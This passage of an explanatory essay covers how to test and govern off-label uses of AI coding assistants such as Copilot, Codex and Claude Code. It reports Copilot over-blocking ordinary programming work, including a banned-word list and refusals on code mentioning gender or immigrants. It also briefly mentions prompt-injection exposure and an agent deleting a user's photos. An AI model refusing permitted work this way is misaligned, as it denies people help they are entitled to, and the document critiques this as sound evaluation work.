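Once off-label sessions make up 2% of use, they cause half of all failures. A company could then run thousands of coding tests and still miss the sessions that cause the other half. If off-label use reached 20%, improving the model's programming enough to halve its coding failure rate, from 0.1% to 0.05%, would lower the overall rate only from 1.08% to 1.04%.

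The figures are invented, and real failure rates outside programming might be much closer to those in programming. The calculation also gives every failure the same weight, whether the assistant wrote a clumsy sentence or paid the wrong supplier. So the number of sessions should be only one factor in choosing what to test.

### Matching the tests to the uses

Four things about a use are worth writing down before choosing a test: what people are doing, who they are, how far a mistake can travel before someone notices it (its exposure), and how bad the result would be (its severity). The following table does this for an imaginary company with 100,000 sessions a month, a fifth of them off-label:

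| Use | Users | Sessions a month | Exposure | Severity | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | Programmers | 80,000 | Colleagues and automatic tests catch most mistakes | Moderate | Tasks from the company's own projects |
| Letters and summaries | Office staff | 15,000 | The author reads the text before sending it | Low | A few hundred real tasks that staff grade |
| Spreadsheets and expense claims | Office staff who can't read code | 4,900 | The agent changes original files, and totals may go straight to payroll | High | Whole tasks on copied folders, with errors planted in the receipts |
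| Ranking job applicants | Personnel staff | 80 | Applicants never see the mistake | High | A legal check, then identical applications under different names |
| Health worries and distress | Anyone, sometimes in a crisis | 20 | Nobody else sees the reply | Severe | Long conversations that clinicians grade |
| Weapons or cyberattacks | A rare, determined misuser | None seen | The harm falls on other people | Extreme | A search for the ability with safeguards off, then attacks on the safeguards |

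All of these tests except the search for dangerous abilities should run in the actual product, with its usual instructions, tools and permissions. A company that only uses the assistant can generally leave that search to the developer, but not the other tests, because their results depend on the company's own staff, files and settings.

For the common uses, a rough estimate of what failures cost helps to divide the testing effort. If a failure costs $50 in programming, $5 in a letter and $200 in a spreadsheet, then at the failure rates from the last example, programming failures cost 80,000 × 0.1% × $50 = $4,000 a month, letter failures cost 15,000 × 5% × $5 = $3,750, and spreadsheet failures cost 4,900 × 5% × $200 = $49,000. Spreadsheets deserve most of the testing, although they make up less than 5% of the sessions.

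This method breaks down for the rarest uses. At a 5% failure rate, 20 conversations about health a month would produce one failure a month, and nobody can sensibly put a price on that failure. For these uses, the decision to test should depend only on how severe a failure would be. The test also has to be fairly large. If 300 test conversations pass without a serious failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. At 20 conversations a month, a rate just under 1% could still mean two or three serious failures a year.

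Before running each test, the evaluator should write its pass mark in the table, along with any minimum level of use needed for the result to matter.

### When to test again

xAI's current framework has a useful list of occasions for new tests. In it, xAI plans a full assessment of its most advanced models at least once a year, and may run smaller ones after it updates a model, after a serious incident, when changes in a model's use or integration materially increase the risk, and when its earlier reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. For a company that runs a coding assistant, changes in the harness, the standing instructions, the tools or the permissions belong on the list as well. Connecting the assistant to a mailbox can matter more than replacing its model.

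"Materially increase" is too vague to act on, but the calculation of the mix supplies a number. If *L* is the highest overall failure rate the company will accept, *c* the rate in coding and *o* the rate in off-label use, the off-label share reaches the limit at

*s* = (*L* − *c*) / (*o* − *c*)

With a limit of 0.5% and the rates used before, that is (0.5 − 0.1) / (5 − 0.1), or about 8%.

The off-label failure rate is an estimate. If it comes from 10 failures in 200 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%. It is safer to assume 9%. The company would then reach its limit when only 4.5% of sessions were off-label, so it should test again at about that share. A share that starts at 1% and doubles every three months gets there in under seven months, before a yearly assessment is due.

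If the failure rate for each use stays the same, a change in the mix of uses calls only for a new calculation. But the rates may change too, because new users often differ from earlier ones. The first non-programmers to try a coding agent tend to be enthusiasts who are good at describing what they want, and the people who follow them may not be. The off-label failure rate could then rise along with the off-label share, and the evaluator needs fresh requests from the newcomers to find out.

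When the model changes, the evaluator can rerun the old tasks on the new version and compare the results. Small sets of tasks will miss quite large changes. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, the evaluator needs about 430 tasks for each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions do the same tasks.

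## Restricting, warning or adopting the new use

Tests can show how well an assistant does an unplanned job, but someone still has to decide whether people should keep using it that way. The product's maker can block the use, withdraw the product, warn users or officially support the use. Between them, GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried all four. An organisation that runs an assistant for its own staff has much the same choices.

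### Blocking requests

A provider can restrict a coding assistant to coding topics by putting a filter between the user and the model. In May 2026, GitHub described such a filter in its documentation for Copilot Chat. The filter checked both prompts and replies, and blocked "harmful, offensive, or off-topic content". GitHub also warned that a question about something other than code might get an irrelevant answer or a message that Copilot couldn't help.

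By August, GitHub was publishing an application card that describes a narrower filter, which blocks harmful content "when enabled". The card doesn't mention filtering off-topic content. Copilot Chat's stated scope hasn't changed, and it is still "not designed to answer non-coding questions". GitHub may have stopped filtering by topic, or it may only have stopped describing that filtering. A company that relies on Copilot Chat to refuse off-topic requests should test it with one, such as a request for a soup recipe.

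"Off-topic" is harder to define than "harmful", because programs deal with all kinds of subjects. Someone writing payroll software may need to ask how sick pay works, and someone building a hospital database may need a list of symptoms. A filter that blocks these questions hinders programming.

As with usage classifiers, such mistakes matter most when the target is rare. If 1% of requests are off-topic and the filter classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it blocks about five programming requests for every off-topic one. GitHub's card lists safety tests for content such as hate and violence, but no test of how often the filter blocks harmless requests.

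An early version of Copilot used a crude filter. In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it came with a list of 1,170 blocked words, stored in coded form. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal" as well as offensive terms. Dolan-Gavitt called it "not a very sophisticated approach", and thought some entries were there to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect users. Because a word list ignores context, it could block harmless uses, such as a country name in a delivery form's menu.

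In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a discussion on GitHub's community forum, users complained that Copilot stopped completing code that contained "gender" or "sex". One of them worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary data. Chen and colleagues had found that Codex often treated gender as binary when it completed such code, so GitHub had some reason for caution. But Copilot gave no explanation when it stopped, and another user reported the behaviour as a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented".

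In *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*, a developer asked Copilot to write functions that looked up statistics about Canadian cities. It wrote the ones for population, age, income and university education, but stalled on the percentages of immigrants and transgender people. To check whether unusual statistics were the problem, he tried the percentage of data scientists, and Copilot wrote that function without trouble. This was a sensible control, but he reported only one example of each and could only infer that a filter was responsible. If he was right, Copilot gives analysts less help with studying immigrants than with studying graduates.

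A filter is failing if it draws complaints from people who use the product for its stated purpose, or if staff move their off-topic work to tools that the organisation doesn't control. Filters also miss some off-topic requests, so the model still has to respond acceptably to those. For an agent, limiting the folders, accounts and networks it can reach often makes more sense than limiting the subjects people can raise.

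### Withdrawing the product

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down code-davinci-002 and three other original Codex models on March 23, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models.

Users posted OpenAI's email in *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. OpenAI wrote that Codex had been a free limited beta since 2021, and that the GPT-3.5 models had become good enough at coding to replace it. The company told customers to switch to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

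But many of them weren't using Codex for coding. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, noted that people used it "for all sorts of other purposes". Someone studying its answers to medical questions needed to know whether the new model answered them equally well, but the only relevant phrase in the email was "flexible natural language capabilities". Even for programming, the switch was not simple. One forum user had prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, while GPT-3.5-Turbo could take only 4,096. Another had adapted a product to Codex and found that it needed further changes to work with ChatGPT.

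Researchers had a more serious problem because they could no longer check each other's results. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* that if a newer model gives a different result, nobody can tell whether the change of model or a flaw in the original study explains the difference. They found 96 computer science papers with "Codex" in the abstract. This is a rough count of the studies that used the model, since some of these papers may only discuss it and other papers may have used it without naming it in the abstract.

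The announcement also interrupted work in progress. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) says that losing Codex within days would have "seriously compromised" an experiment with students that was then under way. Madaan and colleagues had already written in 2022 that they were unsure whether free access would last. They published their code and the model's outputs, so others can still examine what Codex wrote, though they can't run it again.

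OpenAI soon partly relented. The Decoder quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman: "We didn’t realize how much people liked this model". He said the company would continue to support Codex for researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that researchers had to apply, that OpenAI hadn't said who qualified, and that the access was for an unspecified "limited period of time". OpenAI later set January 4, 2024, as the final shutdown date for code-davinci-002.

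OpenAI's spokesperson, Logan Kilpatrick, defended the decision by pointing out that Codex had been free, in beta and heavily limited in use from the start. That is a fair answer to anyone who thought OpenAI had promised to keep Codex running, but it didn't help people whose work depended on it. The limits may also have hidden this dependence, because a hundred research groups sending a few thousand requests each would hardly show up in a company's traffic figures.

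People who use a model off-label can come to depend on it even though its maker regards it as replaceable. The maker compares the old and new models on the intended use, and may not know that the old one was better at something else. Before withdrawing a model, a provider should count requests and also ask users what they use it for.

OpenAI now normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised ones, including Codex variants. It gave about the minimum for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, announcing the retirement on April 22, 2026, and shutting the model down on July 23. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, as it does for several retired general models.

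Longer notice hasn't solved the problem for research. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of cases, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication, and in 2.9% it had already been retired. Not every mention means a result depends on the model, but two years is a short time to repeat a medical study.

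Downloadable models avoid this risk, though they may perform less well and need expensive hardware. Evaluators should also keep their own copies of their tests. OpenAI is closing its Evals platform, which customers used to test models, on November 30, 2026.

### Warning users

A warning is much cheaper than a filter and doesn't block any use of the model. But users still have to check the output themselves, and they may overlook the warning among everything else the company publishes about the product.

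GitHub's application card advises users to limit their prompts to coding, but the company's marketing has gradually moved away from that advice. In January 2024, GitHub published a list of ten "unexpected" ways to use Copilot, though nearly all were ordinary programming work, such as writing commit messages, explaining error messages and documenting code. The most unusual was a program, written with Copilot's help, that closed more than 1,600 invalid reports on a software project.

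GitHub's *Not just for developers* makes a much broader claim, calling Copilot "a productivity powerhouse for everyone". It recommends Copilot to product managers, security staff and others for tidying notes, checking documents for typos and style, and processing spreadsheets. A product manager who has read both pages can't easily tell whether proofreading a press release is an intended use.

The spreadsheet example is a better use of Copilot than it sounds. The user asks for a Python program that splits a list of tasks into a separate file for each person, with an explanation for someone who has never used Python. The program creates new files, so the original should survive a mistake. The user can't judge the code but can count the rows in the new files and compare the total with the original. This will catch missing tasks, though not tasks filed under the wrong person. A useful warning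 would include a check like this.

GitHub warns about nonsensical answers, which users will notice without help. They are more likely to miss the omission of an important condition from a fluent summary. Elsewhere on the card, GitHub warns that mistakes may be hard to detect and that people may rely on Copilot too much, but those warnings apply to all uses.

Kilpatrick's defence of the Codex shutdown shows the limits of warnings. OpenAI had labelled the model a beta for about a year and a half, and people still built products and studies on it. An organisation can test whether a warning works by measuring the discouraged use before and after issuing it, and by asking some users what they remember of the warning. If that use hasn't changed and few people remember the warning, it isn't protecting users, though it may protect the provider legally.

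### Adopting the use: Claude Code and Cowork

Anthropic officially adopted the use of Claude Code for non-coding work within about a year of noticing it. Boris Cherny, an engineer at the company, said people had used the tool this way since its launch. His examples, quoted by VentureBeat, included holiday research, slide decks, sorting email, cancelling subscriptions, recovering wedding photos from a hard drive and controlling an oven. Anthropic says its own marketing and data teams had also begun using Claude Code instead of its chatbot.

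When Anthropic released Cowork on January 12, 2026, it wrote in the announcement, *Cowork* (2026), that developers had used Claude Code for coding and then "for almost everything else", and that Cowork was "built on the very same foundations". This fits Willison's view in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (2026) that Claude Code had always been a general agent "disguised as a developer tool" and mainly lacked a suitable interface.

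Anthropic let the new users choose which folders and connected services Claude can see, and made Claude ask before taking significant actions. It also added skills, which are packaged instructions, for making documents and presentations. It warned that Claude could delete files if told to, might misunderstand instructions and was exposed to prompt injection. In the same announcement, it encouraged people to try "things you don't expect to work", even though a failed attempt could damage original files in a connected folder.

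The announcement gives no results from tests of office tasks or of how well the new users supervised the agent. Anthropic called Cowork a research preview and said it was releasing the tool early to learn what people would use it for. It started with subscribers on its most expensive individual plans, but opened Cowork to cheaper plans after four days and to business customers after eleven, which left little time to learn from one group before adding the next.

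When Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) raised the problem of AI tools producing error-filled work, Anthropic's answer was that Cowork had the same architecture as Claude Code. Software engineers relied on Claude Code, the company said, and wouldn't trust it if they constantly had to clean up after it. But engineers have automatic tests, version control and the ability to read the code. The errors that cause trouble are those nobody catches:

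uncaught errors = failure rate × (1 − share of failures the user catches)

Suppose the agent fails at 5% of tasks, whoever uses it. If engineers catch 90% of the failures, 0.5% of their tasks end in an uncaught error. If office workers catch 20%, 4% of theirs do, which is eight times as many. These numbers are invented, but they show why engineers' trust in an agent isn't good evidence that it is ready for an accounts department.

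Asking users for approval before significant actions has the same weakness, as Nick Davidov's account of his family's deleted photos suggests. Users who approve nearly every request within a second or two probably aren't checking what they approve.

### Codex for office work

OpenAI widened the uses of Codex in stages. Its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 2026) announced that teams could share Codex-powered agents that prepare reports or write code. The agents work within permissions the organisation sets.

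In June, OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026) acknowledged that Codex "started as a tool for software development" and presented new features for analysts, marketers, bankers and others. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is turning Codex from a coding tool into an enterprise work*, six sets of job-specific add-ons connected Codex to 62 business applications and included 110 automated skills. Users could also edit results in place and turn a spreadsheet into a web application for their colleagues. The Next Web thought it was still unproven whether the preview was reliable, secure and easy enough to audit for large companies.

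On July 9, OpenAI added an agent called ChatGPT Work to its chatbot. It has "Codex technology built-in" and can spend hours producing documents, spreadsheets and slides (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). Users can follow its progress, redirect it and approve important actions (Tarre, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work for workplace automation*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* compares the launch to Anthropic's move from Claude Code to Cowork and calls it "likely a rebrand".

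ChatGPT Work runs on GPT-5.6, so it doesn't break OpenAI's promise to keep GPT-5.1-Codex-Max out of general chat applications. But within eight months of that promise, OpenAI had put the technology behind its coding agent into its main chat product. An evaluator who had skipped office tasks because of the coding label would have had very little time to test them.

The new features make office work easier to hand over to the agent, and the permissions and approvals give people some control, but none of these is evidence that an expense claim is correct. An agent connected to more applications can leak more data and change more records, so adopting a use can increase both the damage a mistake does and the number of people who might make one.

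### A procedure for deciding

A provider, or an organisation that runs an assistant for its staff, can decide about each use separately:

1. **Measure demand.** Count the people as well as the sessions, and ask them what they would do without the assistant. If hardly anyone would miss it and a failure would be minor, an accurate warning is enough.
2. **Judge the worst likely failure.** Consider who would suffer and whether anyone could undo the damage. If it could be grave or permanent, restrict the use first and test it afterwards, however popular it is.
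3. **Measure how well users check the output.** Give them finished work with planted errors and count how many they find. About 100 planted errors, spread over many users, will measure the share to within ten percentage points.
4. **Test before changing the label.** Have people from the new group do whole tasks in the actual product, and set the highest acceptable rate of uncaught errors beforehand. If the limit is 1% and the agent fails at 5% of tasks, users must catch at least 80% of the failures.
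5. **Change everything that describes or limits the use.** The documentation, advertising, standing instructions, filters and permissions should all agree. Set a date for looking at the decision again.

For some of the uses in the imaginary company described earlier, the procedure might give these results:

| Use | Can the user check the output? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and summaries | Usually, by comparing them with the source | Warn now, and adopt if the tests go well |
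| Expense claims | Partly | Allow on copied folders, with a person checking totals before payment, and adopt only after testing |
| Ranking job applicants | Rarely, because a fair-looking list can hide bias | Block until the legal check and the tests are complete |
| Health worries and distress | Rarely | Test and improve the replies, and direct people to help |

Messages from people in distress are an exception to the rule of restricting first, because a filter can't stop someone from typing that they are in trouble. It can only change the reply they get, and an error message would be a poor one.

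A use sometimes fails its tests after people already depend on it. The provider should then tell them which tasks failed, give them time to move, and let them try the replacement on their own work before it removes the old version. If the failures are dangerous, the provider has to stop the use at once, but it can still let people retrieve their files and past results.
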